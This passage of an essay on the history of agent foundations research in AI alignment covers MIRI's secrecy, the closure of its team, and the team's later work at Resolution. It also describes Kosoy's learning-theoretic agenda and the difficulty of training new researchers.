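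Soares acknowledged the drawbacks. He expected MIRI to have more trouble finding and assessing new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations, and he intended to work hard to reduce this problem. He also expected MIRI to get less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and outsiders to learn less from MIRI. In the same document he wrote that field-building was not MIRI's aim, since many other people were doing it and MIRI's strength was research on the central problems.

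Some publication and teaching continued under the policy. Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, and Garrabrant wrote exercises for people new to the field. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers to the fifth annual programme in August 2019. Participants would spend several days doing research alongside MIRI staff and could learn in person what MIRI had not written down.

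Keeping research private could be a considerable loss for people outside MIRI. Garrabrant had predicted how much public progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas. Progress in three fell short of his predictions, but MIRI warned against using these scores to judge its overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than he expected. In November 2018, Soares said he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." The paper was still forthcoming in May 2019. A student elsewhere who wanted to work on the problem could not learn from the solution or check it.

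Secrecy may also have slowed the research. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding*, wrote that private work lacks the feedback that public work receives, and that this seemed to slow it significantly. He acknowledged that some people at MIRI thought the opposite. No evidence shows how many potential successors MIRI lost through the policy, but Soares had predicted a loss of this kind.

### What MIRI's judgment is worth

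Some people treat the closure as evidence against agent foundations as a whole. One argued online that MIRI was the first organisation to fund AI safety research and had enough money to continue, so its decision to stop should count as evidence. This is reasonable for an outsider who cannot assess the mathematics, because Yudkowsky and Soares had worked on these problems for years and had wanted them to be solvable. But they were also unusually pessimistic about nearly everyone's alignment research. Their verdict would be stronger evidence that agent foundations is less promising than other agendas if they had been hopeful about those agendas.

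One person replied that MIRI had judged its own approach, not every theory of agents. They were hopeful about natural abstractions (Wentworth's subject), singular learning theory, computational mechanics and the study of agents with incomplete preferences. As far as they knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had paid attention only to natural abstractions. MIRI's phrase "this type of work" is too vague to show how much research the judgment covers. If the objection is that pure theory takes too long, it also applies to much work that MIRI never did, but less so to theories that researchers can already test on neural networks.

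Others read the verdict as mainly a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in forty years can agree with MIRI that the research moves slowly and still want to fund it. Most of the MIRI researchers polled in 2023 expected human-level AI within ten years, but one estimated 52 years. In a later discussion, a MIRI employee speaking only for himself called the team a clear success for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is consistent with closing the team, since past success does not guarantee that the next results will arrive soon enough.

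MIRI's new policy was to campaign for a government halt to AI development, which would give researchers the time that MIRI thought they lacked. One critic asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the research that people would need during a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares had a partial answer, because they wanted humanity to use the halt to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the more capable people who resulted. The critic replied that those people would still benefit from earlier work. They would also benefit from teachers, and if a halt came in ten years and no mentors were left, newcomers would have to reconstruct the subject from its papers.

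A MIRI staff member replied to the critic that MIRI still supported some alignment research and was open to projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member personally thought it was good that the research existed. If this account is right, short timelines were only part of the reason for the closure, and the leaders also doubted that agent foundations would achieve enough with extra time, compared with other things MIRI could support.

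One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against its separation from MIRI, then changed his mind after talking to the researchers. He concluded that they would be better off in their own institution, where they could choose their agendas and control their budget, than in one whose leaders had lost hope in their work. Another person thought the researchers might find it easier outside MIRI to raise money from funders who disliked its politics.

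### Mentors, applicants, money and merit

The team had people who could mentor when MIRI closed it. Garrabrant was leading its agent foundations research in 2018, and Demski had worked on the trust problem since the 2013 workshops. It is less certain how willing the team was to teach in its last years, but Demski was teaching mentees less than a year after leaving.

MIRI had plenty of applicants in 2013 and 2018. It gave no comparable figures for 2021 to 2024, though MacDermott described a large pool of untaught juniors in 2023. Money limited hiring in 2013, when MIRI described itself as somewhat short of funds for new researchers. It was much less of a constraint later. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, despite its reservations.

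Before the team left, two of MIRI's leaders had stopped expecting agent foundations research to produce results in time, and MIRI publicly gave this as the reason for the departure. The agenda therefore lost its main institutional home while experienced researchers were still there and wanted to do the work.

A shortage of suitable people may still have mattered earlier. In 2018 Soares said that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and that new staff had needed an extremely close match in research taste. The 2017 programme appealed to MIRI partly because it could use many more kinds of people. If MIRI had known how to teach the research taste it needed, it might have expanded agent foundations instead, and its leaders might have seen faster progress by 2024.

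The 2017 programme counts against this explanation. It had money, a much larger pool of potential recruits and a fast-growing staff, yet its leaders gave up on it after about three years because it too was moving slowly. Adding people does not necessarily make this kind of research fast enough. The comparison is imperfect because the two programmes used different methods and Soares did not know why the second had failed.

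## The former MIRI team from 2024 to 2026

Demski, Garrabrant and their colleague Sam Eisenstat kept working on agent foundations after they left MIRI in June 2024. They had no common employer until 2026, when they joined a new nonprofit called Resolution.

### Teaching without a salary

In August 2024 Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. MIRI's deliberations about closing the team had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting then took up more. He opened a page on Patreon, where supporters pay creators directly. He would have preferred relying on many small donors to regularly justifying his work in grant applications, but he did not expect Patreon to become his main income. One reader promptly signed up for the $500 tier, and others told him to add higher ones.

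People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue his research instead of changing subject. He wanted to do it more openly. MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, partly because he never saw clearly how a good private result would change anything. He planned to publish more and to let outsiders listen to his research calls. Demski had lost his salary, but newcomers could now learn much more from him.

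That autumn he offered to mentor a team at AI Safety Camp without pay. In *Seeking Collaborators* he wrote that, as far as he knew, everyone else who had worked on the tiling problem had stopped. There were many unpublished results and ideas, and he wanted to prepare a few people to make progress with them.

Hanna Gabor, Norman Hsia, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport joined Demski for ten hours a week from January to April 2025. In *Understanding Trust overview presentations* (April 2025), he reported that most of the group planned to keep meeting every Thursday. The weekly meetings were still running in January 2026 and were open to others, so anyone who stayed throughout had a year of contact with him. That is the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Kidd thought new theorists need, although a weekly meeting is much less than full-time training.

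Demski's money problems eased within about a year. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, he received grants and donations in 2025 that funded his research in 2025 and 2026, and had savings or other funds to last beyond that. He also began to publish recordings of his meetings, with minimal editing by AI tools.

He then returned to MATS as a mentor for summer 2026, offering fellows one to two hours of individual meetings a week. MATS lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment theory, so he was not entirely independent by the end of this period.

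### Trust and causality

In 2024, Demski told a reader that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to trust from MIRI's early papers. He thought that probabilistic results could be strong enough and would need less suspicious-looking solutions. A student who learned the subject from the 2013 papers would therefore start with a method that one of the field's leading researchers had abandoned.

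Demski published two papers on trust through ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment. The first, which he had drafted in 2024, has a separate class for actions that modify the agent and assumes that their effects are known and certain. In the second, from 2025, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent assigns a probability to this. That is more realistic, since a robot walking down a staircase might fall and damage its processor without choosing to modify itself. Demski considered the second paper an incremental improvement.

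Demski's interests moved again soon afterwards. In one description of his stream, MATS prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything. In a later description, Demski gives such questions a lower priority and wants to model something closer to what happens at AI companies. He imagines two "logical inductors", idealised reasoners that gradually improve their probabilities for mathematical statements nobody has proved yet. One represents human science and the other an AI system, and the problem is to work out when the human one should trust the other.

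Garrabrant and Eisenstat worked on a different problem, the mathematics of cause and effect. Researchers usually represent causes as a graph with arrows between variables and use it to tell which variables are independent. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, showed that this method fails when one variable completely determines another. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of its particles' energies. Suppose a thermometer reading depends on the temperature plus some random error. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the reading from the particles' energies, and someone who knows the energies learns nothing more about it from the temperature. In general, no causal graph represents both facts correctly.

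The paper replaces the graph with a list of independent background variables, from which everything else can be computed. The "history" of a variable is the set of background variables it depends on. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. Garrabrant and his coauthors proved that this happens exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every choice of probabilities for the background variables. The theorem also covers cases when something is already known. If two coins are tossed separately but an observer knows that they landed the same way up, each coin's history includes both coins, because either one now reveals the other.

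This paper is only weak evidence that the work continued after MIRI, because it appeared six months after the team left, reframes an earlier theory of Garrabrant's, and still lists MIRI as an affiliation for four of its six authors. However, two of those four also listed another affiliation (PIBBSS for Magdalena Wache, independent for Matthias Mayer) and contributed as much as Garrabrant, so by then people outside the core team could do advanced work on the subject.

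### Condensation, a theory of concepts

Condensation is better evidence, although Eisenstat may have begun it at MIRI. In 2025 he published the main paper, which is about when two minds that organise the same information separately will arrive at matching concepts. This matters for alignment because a person can hardly specify a goal for an AI system using a concept the system does not have. In January 2026 Demski said that most of his hope of precisely defining notions such as agency and alignment came from condensation.

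*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explained the idea with an information desk. Clerks look up answers in notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook labeled with any of them. The aim is for the clerk to carry as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary compression aims only to make the whole record short, and people often have to unpack an entire compressed file to find one fact.

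Let X_A be the answers to a set of questions A, and Y_B the notebook labelled with the set of questions B. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to write something down. In the simplest version of the theory, the cost of answering A is

cost(A) = Σ H(Y_B), summed over every B that overlaps A

This cost is always at least H(X_A), the information in the answers themselves. If it equals H(X_A) for every A, the condensation is perfect. Eisenstat also has a more permissive version, in which a notebook can rely on any other notebook that has all of its labels and more, since a clerk who carries the first will always carry the second too.

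*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools. Three more tosses each select one of two words on that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). The three words contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table compares three ways of filing them.

| Words asked for | Fewest bits possible | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | Each word stored whole |
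|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Storing each word whole means reading the topic twice to answer a question about two words. Storing the topic once for words 2 and 3 saves one bit, but only when the question is about both of them. Storing it once for all three words requires reading the fewest bits for every question, and is also how a person would naturally describe the data. A single compressed file could hold everything in four bits, but finding any one word would require reading all four.

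Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must nearly agree. If two people each condense the data perfectly, then for any set of questions, one person's notebooks whose labels include all of those questions together determine the contents of the other's, and vice versa. Each person can therefore translate the other's concepts, even if they divided the information among their notebooks differently.

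The theory has serious limits. Demski pointed out that some data have no condensation close to perfect. The theory also ignores the effort of computing an answer once the clerk has the notebooks, and Demski found the rule about fetching notebooks hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. Kirchner tried the cost measure on features extracted from small language models and got sensible results, but he had not tested the theorem's central claim, that two good condensations agree.

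In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat began a survey of open problems and asked anyone working seriously on them to contact him. One problem concerns scale. In a picture of a tree, one concept might give the position of the whole tree and another the shape of a branch. His strongest results require that an observer can work out the tree's position without looking at the branch. This is reasonable if the tree is much larger than the branch, but less so if their sizes are similar.

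He also wrote that he had defined the survey's main concept, "almost perfect condensation", slightly differently in different places, and that it had no good reference yet. Much of the theory still depended on access to him. A capable mathematician could start from his list, but would probably soon have to ask him which definition to use and why.

Others were learning it, though. In early 2026, Jeremy Gillen cowrote an explanation that connects condensation to Wentworth's work on abstractions. Kaarel Hänni gave Eisenstat some of the ideas behind the list of problems. Gillen and Hänni both later joined the new team, apparently without going through a formal training programme run by the former MIRI researchers.

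### Resolution and the new team

In June 2026, researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, founded Resolution, first called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Clark reported in *Import AI 461*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that the founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time employees within about two years and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

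They soon raised more than that. In July, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million, including a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depended on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution reported that the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive called it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant so far.

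Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had funded MIRI despite its doubts about the research. The new grant supports a portfolio of approaches, any of which might fail and many of which involve experiments on current AI systems, so it is poor evidence that the funder had changed its mind about agent foundations. Resolution's launch post mentioned agent foundations as one part of its interest in game theory. The funder backed an organisation that might hire agent foundations researchers and left that choice to its directors.

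Later in 2026, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Hänni would continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Their first projects were on concepts (building on condensation), trust, and better foundations for game theory.

Gillen wrote that this research, like most AI safety work in his opinion, would probably not be very useful if superintelligence arrived soon, and that delaying or stopping the race to build it was generally more important. He still saw value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will need. MIRI's leaders held similar views about urgency and closed their team, so the two groups disagree less about the forecast than about whether the research is worth supporting alongside other efforts. Resolution thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away and hopes to make theoretical work much faster.

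### Who will train newcomers

According to the launch post, Resolution will hire experienced researchers but does not "currently plan to recruit or develop" people who still need substantial mentorship. The founders acknowledged that this might reduce opportunities for that group and called the effect unwelcome. Gillen, by contrast, announced that the agent foundations team will soon recruit more experienced researchers and later plans "to hire interns and junior researchers".

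The two statements may be compatible. Resolution's directors have considerable freedom over hiring in their own areas, and the word "currently" allows for a later change. A junior researcher with a doctorate in logic might need little supervision. But interns usually need more, so the team will probably have to make an exception to the policy or persuade Resolution to change it. The team does not appear to have announced any interns or juniors by early December 2026.

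The policy matters beyond Resolution because there are few experienced theorists. The founders wrote that a shortage of experienced people for founding teams was already one of the obstacles to spending the money available for alignment, and that Resolution might make it worse by recruiting from the same small group. If a mentor leaves a small training programme for Resolution and stops teaching, the field loses the people that mentor would have trained. Resolution has a further reason to recruit quickly because the $52 million depends partly on hiring.

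Resolution's founders have suggested some remedies. They are interested in posts like university postdocs for younger people with their own research ideas, and they have talked to organisations that specialise in training. A small part of the grant is for research outside Resolution and for services shared by the wider community. Staff can also teach elsewhere. MATS's page *Alex Holness-Tofts* lists that cofounder as a mentor in founding organisations and building the field, not in theory.

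### AI as a substitute for junior researchers

Resolution intends to use AI for much of the work that a professor might give to students, such as trying out informal proofs, writing code and running experiments. People will choose the research directions and check the results, with help from AI models that check each other. Rapid improvements in coding agents since late 2025 encouraged the founders, as did recent mathematical results by AI, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart.

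They were much less confident about judgment. The launch post describes the choice of theorems, definitions and experiments as tacit knowledge that models did not yet have to the same degree as the best human researchers. They did not know how to transfer this knowledge deliberately. Their plan is to gather experts, give them many occasions to exercise judgment and collect data from which models might learn. They warned that the process might not work in time and that some mistakes would be very hard to catch.

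Resolution's main safeguard is to combine theory with experiments, since a false idea that passes one kind of test may fail the other. This safeguard is weaker for agent foundations, which has few experiments. If an AI system proved a correct but empty theorem, like the one behind the procrastination paradox, a proof checker would accept it, and an experienced person would still have to notice that it was empty.

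Kirchner's experiments with condensation are an example of this division of labour. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the code. Kirchner was misled for a while by a poor threshold for deciding when a feature counted as present, and he fixed the problem by varying the threshold. A student who had written the code could have learned from that mistake. If experienced people and AI tools do all such work, fewer students will get the practice.

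The worked example, with its replacement number of 1.2, gives a sense of the possible effect. If AI leads each mentor to take one trainee every two years instead of two a year, and nothing else changes, the number falls to

8 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.3

Each generation of mentors would be less than a third the size of the one before. AI might also have the opposite effect by freeing mentors' time for teaching or helping trainees learn faster.

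Whether a low replacement number would matter depends on timing. If superintelligence arrives in three years, few people who start now will be ready to train anyone by then, so a policy of hiring only experienced researchers does the agenda little harm. The same is true if models acquire good research judgment before today's mentors retire. The agenda would suffer if superintelligence took longer and AI became excellent at proofs but remained unreliable at judging which ones matter. The field would then need human judgment for decades, after several years in which its best-funded theoretical organisation had trained few people.

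### What two years without an employer cost

The group always had someone able to mentor. Demski was willing to do it without pay, and Eisenstat invited people to work with him on condensation. Much less is known about Garrabrant's teaching in this period. There were also suitable newcomers, since four people joined Demski's project and two became his coauthors, though he did not report how many had applied.

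The immediate problem in 2024 was a lack of money, which delayed Demski's research and left his first teaching unpaid but did not make him leave the subject. MIRI's leaders had already publicly explained their doubts about the work's prospects, but those doubts evidently did not convince the donors who paid for Demski's research in 2025. So losing their institution did not remove these mentors from the field.

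The clearest loss was the months of Demski's time that went to MIRI's deliberations and to looking for money. The group probably also trained fewer people than it otherwise would have. At the rate in the worked example, three mentors would take on 12 people in two years. Demski taught four at AI Safety Camp and then some at MATS, and the others may have taught people informally. At the example's rates for trainees who stay and become mentors, four trainees would produce an average of only 0.3 successors. The group also had no junior jobs for anyone who wanted to continue after a short programme.

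Two years is short compared with the decade or so that a generation of mentors lasts, and the researchers kept their knowledge and working relationships throughout. Demski's second essay on condensation, *Condensation and relevance* (January 2026), came out of conversations with Eisenstat. He already had funding for all of 2026 when Resolution was founded, so the work on trust would probably have continued for a while without Resolution. The team would have been much harder to bring back together if all three had taken jobs at AI companies in 2024.

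## The learning-theoretic agenda: a willing mentor without money

Vanessa Kosoy founded the learning-theoretic agenda, a branch of agent foundations that builds on the mathematical theory of machine learning. She had money for her own research, but in 2025 she cancelled a training programme because she could not fund it. Demski, by contrast, kept teaching after he lost his salary.

### What the agenda tries to prove

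The goal of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use such a theory to define what it means for an AI system to be aligned and to prove that a particular design meets the definition under certain assumptions. Cryptographers already work this way. Their proofs do not protect someone who chooses a weak password, but they reduce a vague worry about security to a list of assumptions that people can check.

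Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible explanation of what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and it has other flaws, which Kosoy uses as a list of problems to solve.

Many of the theorems Vanessa Kosoy wants are regret bounds. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, explains regret as the difference between an agent's score and the score of the best possible agent. A regret bound limits this difference. If the score measures something people care about, the bound also limits how badly the agent can fail them.

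Most known regret bounds assume that the world contains no traps, meaning mistakes an agent can never recover from. Suppose that in one world pressing button A leads to a high reward forever and pressing button B leads to a low one forever, and that in another world the buttons are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot guarantee low regret, because its first press permanently determines its reward.

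One of Kosoy's solutions lets the agent hand decisions to a human. The agent acts alone only when it is fairly confident that the human could have done the same thing, and it asks for help less often as it learns. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this arrangement, assuming that the human avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. These assumptions are strong but explicit, so anyone who doubts the result can see what to dispute.

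### Planning with a set of probabilities

Another difficulty is that the truth may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of its world, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict well. This works if one of the descriptions is true, but an agent that is part of the world cannot hold a complete description of it. For example, if Alice tried to predict Bob by simulating him while he simulated her, she would never finish.

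Kosoy and Appel's answer, infra-Bayesianism, allows incomplete hypotheses. Kosoy explained in a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that it borrows from imprecise probability theory, which is used mostly by decision theorists and economists. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It rates each plan by its lowest expected score across the set and picks the plan with the highest rating.

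For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a longer road. Crossing the bridge earns 10 points if it is open and nothing if it is closed, while taking the road earns 6 points either way.

| Robot's probability that the bridge is open | Value of the bridge | Value of the road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 6 | Bridge |
| Anything from 40% to 90% | 4, the worst case | 6 | Road |

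This is more moderate than assuming the worst will happen. If the road earned only 3 points, the second robot would choose the bridge, because even at 40% the bridge is worth 4. A robot that assumed the bridge was closed would still take the road.

In general, if H is the set of distributions, the score that the agent can guarantee is

value(H) = max over plans of (min over P in H of the expected score under P)

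For the second robot this is 6. An agent usually does not know at first which of several sets is right. The aim is to prove that it will learn enough to score, in the long run, about as much as the right set guarantees.

A set can also describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of zeros and ones in which every odd-numbered digit is zero. The set contains every distribution that fits this rule, whatever it predicts for the even-numbered digits. An agent that earns a point for each correct guess is sure to get at least half the points if it always guesses zero, even if the even-numbered digits follow a pattern that no computer could work out.

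The same method helps with Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. Because the predictor simulates the player, the player cannot also simulate the predictor, and so lacks a complete description of the situation. Kosoy told Petillo, in an interview for a general audience, that she had shown that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in such problems.

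The theory gets much harder once the agent learns something. If it updates each distribution in the set separately, it may abandon the plan it rated best at the start. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace the plain set with a more general object that has its own update rule. A newcomer who understands the robot example in ten minutes may need months to learn this part of the theory.

### What a newcomer has to learn

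MATS's *Agent foundations* page asked Kosoy's applicants for a background in the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis. The last two are necessary because a set of distributions over every possible future lies in an infinite-dimensional space. The extras included complexity theory, statistical learning theory, control theory, game theory and category theory. Applicants also needed to have proved difficult original theorems and to be able to turn a vague idea into a rigorous one.

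Few people have all this and also want to work on alignment. Those who do must then learn why the problems matter. Kosoy admitted in 2023 that most of the agenda's writing was technical and left readers confused about its purpose, which she kept having to explain in private conversations. One early explainer of infra-Bayesianism found the original posts very dense, but attributed this to the theory's complexity rather than any lack of intuition in its inventors.

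The written material has improved since then. Kosoy posted a reading list in November 2023 and video lectures in October 2024. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) introduces the motivation for infra-Bayesianism from the beginning. Someone working alone now has a much better chance than in 2021, but still needs another person to comment on a draft proof.

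Kosoy came to the subject without a formal apprenticeship. She has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked in software for many years, mainly on computer vision. She read about AIXI by chance and began posting her own ideas online, and MIRI later offered to pay her for the work. Her example shows that a strong mathematician can enter alignment theory through reading and online discussion, but she was starting her own agenda and did not have to catch up on an existing one.

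### Attempts to train successors

Kosoy advertised twice in spring 2022, first for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism and then for a mathematician to work on the agenda. That September she announced a prize from ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit where she directs AI research, for work on the agenda. She then mentored in MATS's winter 2022 cohort.

By October 2023, one scholar from that cohort had a long-term position working on the agenda. Kosoy listed three published examples of the cohort's work and mentioned a fourth, still unpublished, that she thought was the most impressive. If each had a different author, at least one in four stayed, compared with 15% in the worked example. One person is far too few to establish a rate, but this doesn't suggest that her trainees were unusually likely to leave.

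She had also planned to bring newcomers to Israel for a short internship. After the war began in October 2023, she postponed it indefinitely and joined MATS's winter 2023 programme as a mentor at the last moment. War can hold back an agenda regardless of its merit or the supply of mentors, though in this case an existing programme could take the internship's place.

Kosoy proposed her own programme in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (February 2025). It would run from the end of May to the end of August and take two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs. They would receive a stipend, talk to her by video every week and meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She intended to do most of the mentoring herself. Applicants would first have to solve several mathematical problems.

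Most participants would take an existing idea from the agenda and explain it in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps proving some basic results. A trainee would therefore start by writing up something Kosoy had only had time to outline. This is a sensible way to teach, and it would also have given later newcomers more to read.

Interest was modest at first. Kosoy asked people who had decided not to apply to tell her why. One reader had already asked to see the list of projects, because applying would take a lot of time, and Kosoy added nine examples. Another had put off deciding until after a course on learning theory. With only two to four places, a few good applicants could have been enough.

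She later added a note that the programme would not happen that year "due to lack of funding", and suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS. At an illustrative $5,000 a month, stipends for four people for three months would have cost only $60,000, with travel and the workshop extra.

In January 2026 Kosoy invited applications to work with her in that year's PIBBSS summer fellowship. The content was almost the same as in her cancelled programme, but PIBBSS already had the money and staff to run a fellowship. She could offer exceptional fellows a further paid position only if funding allowed. She has also mentored at AFFINE.

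### Who works on the agenda and who pays

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of three people work full time on the learning-theoretic agenda. It names Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szücs, and lists the agenda's funders as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving.

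Kosoy's group is called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, she asked for money to hire and train a third researcher for about a year, but the appeal raised nothing. She put the past year's spending at about $400,000, funded by ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them decides where it goes.

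So the agenda had several funders for research but had trouble finding any who would pay to enlarge the group. That may reflect doubts about the agenda, but a funder can also think well of two researchers and still consider a new trainee risky. The first two risks Kosoy listed in her appeal were that she would not find a suitable person and that the person she hired would turn out not to be skilled enough.

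The appeal's failure is weak evidence about the agenda's reputation. Nobody commented on the appeal, and many donors may never have seen it.

None of Kosoy's trainees appears to have become a mentor yet. Appel, her closest collaborator, came through MIRI's internship. In her 2025 plan, Kosoy mentioned that others might help with mentoring, but everything important in the plan depended on her. Measured by successors, four years of effort had not yet reduced the agenda's dependence on its founder. Four years is short for this, since a doctoral student who joined in 2022 would only now be finishing.

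The lack of jobs may matter more than the cancelled summer. MATS and PIBBSS can pay for a newcomer's first three months without Kosoy's help, but the newcomer then needs a salary for the years of research it takes to become a mentor.

### Too few qualified readers

In an online discussion, one participant asked a founder of the alignment field what they thought of infra-Bayesianism. The participant would have preferred to assess Kosoy's claims directly, but very few people seemed able to, so the theory had received very little discussion. Those who did discuss it seemed reasonably impressed.

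Byrnes's essay shows how hard Kosoy's work is to understand, even for a willing reader. Byrnes is an alignment researcher, and he wrote the essay with Kosoy's help to explain her work to others. He still rated his confidence in it as low, and Kosoy corrected him on several points, including exactly when the agent in her work on traps may act alone. An ordinary grant reviewer with a few days to spare would understand the work less well than he did.

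A reviewer judging whether the agenda deserves money must be able to follow the proofs and know what alignment requires. University learning theorists can check the theorems but may have no view on whether they make AI safer, and many alignment researchers with strong views on that question cannot follow the proofs. The people who can do both are mostly Kosoy's collaborators and former trainees, whom a cautious funder would not regard as independent.

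Anyone who learns the theory well could mentor others and referee the work. When Kosoy cannot train people, fewer outsiders can assess her results, so funders have less reason to be confident and the next training programme is harder to pay for. Donors who defer to experts, as Kidd did, have hardly any to defer to here.

If the agenda had a serious flaw, the same shortage would mean that few people could find it, and a funder could keep paying for years. Gietelink Oldenziel's warning about false prophets applies to any theory this hard, and an outsider cannot dismiss the warning merely because the theory's author is obviously clever. Kosoy, to her credit, used her MATS page to direct applicants to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists one critic of the agenda, David Matolcsi.

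Kosoy has partly solved this problem by connecting the work to mainstream research. She is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, where her doctoral research is also her alignment research. In *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), she announced a result with Appel that extends a theory by Foster and colleagues to agents that plan with sets of distributions. The original is the most general known theory of regret bounds for agents that learn by trial and error, and its bounds are nearly the best possible for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. The bounds in the extension are not quite as tight.

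Specialists who have never thought about alignment can read that paper and judge whether it is correct and interesting. Their approval would be evidence that Kosoy's group does good mathematics, but not that a finished theory of agents would help anyone build a safe agent.

### The case for the agenda and its distance from current AI

Kosoy mainly argues that experiments alone cannot show how an AI system will behave once it is far more capable than the systems people tested. A trend can continue for years and then break, and someone with no theory of why it held will not see the break coming. She also thinks regulation can only gain time, and that the learning-theoretic agenda is the best use of that time.

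Soares argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding more of them to the same line of research helps little. Kosoy replied in 2023 that her agenda has many "shovel-ready" problems that people can work on in parallel. If she is right, the agenda lost results as well as successors when the programme was cancelled. The projects she listed in 2025 partly support her claim, since each was separate enough to give to one person for a summer.

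The main objection is that the work is far removed from the systems companies are building. Modern AI depends on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Nobody has a good mathematical theory of why deep learning works, which is the reason Kosoy gives for not concentrating on it.

When Petillo asked whether her theory could help to evaluate such systems, she described several routes. Researchers may develop a theory of deep learning, or at least well-supported conjectures about it, and combine this with the theory of agents. They may instead use the theory of agents to design algorithms that replace deep learning. If neither happens, engineers could build systems by analogy with simple algorithms that mathematicians have proved aligned. Deep Q-learning, a method for training networks to play games, is a precedent for this last route because it is modeled on a simpler method that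 people understand mathematically.

The analogy is the easiest of these to achieve, but it gives up most of the agenda's appeal, because a proof about a simple algorithm guarantees nothing about a network that resembles it. New algorithms would keep the guarantees but would have to compete with deep learning, on which companies have already spent enormous sums. The agenda therefore depends heavily on a theory of deep learning that Kosoy hopes other people will produce.

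In 2025 a sceptic pressed her on this. He expected that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with large language models would be a modest change in how companies train them, and that few of the theorems would still apply to it. Kosoy answered that she does not usually see making such models safer as a workable route to alignment, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can tell which routes are promising. She declined to discuss practical versions in public because the information might be dangerous. The sceptic accepted this but pointed out that the conversation could then go no further. MIRI's secrecy caused a similar problem, although Kosoy publishes most of her mathematics.

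Byrnes had a different doubt, about Kosoy's hope of ruling out many kinds of bad behaviour indirectly, by proving that an agent will score well on an objective under which bad behaviour scores badly. Byrnes suspected that a powerful AI would improve its own hypotheses through planning and reflection, and could go wrong while doing so. Researchers would then have to exclude those failures before they could prove any regret bound. Kosoy replied to a related worry, that real systems may not be Bayesian, in her comments on his essay. She makes no strong claim about how they will work inside, and uses Bayesian regret bounds only as a standard for them to meet.

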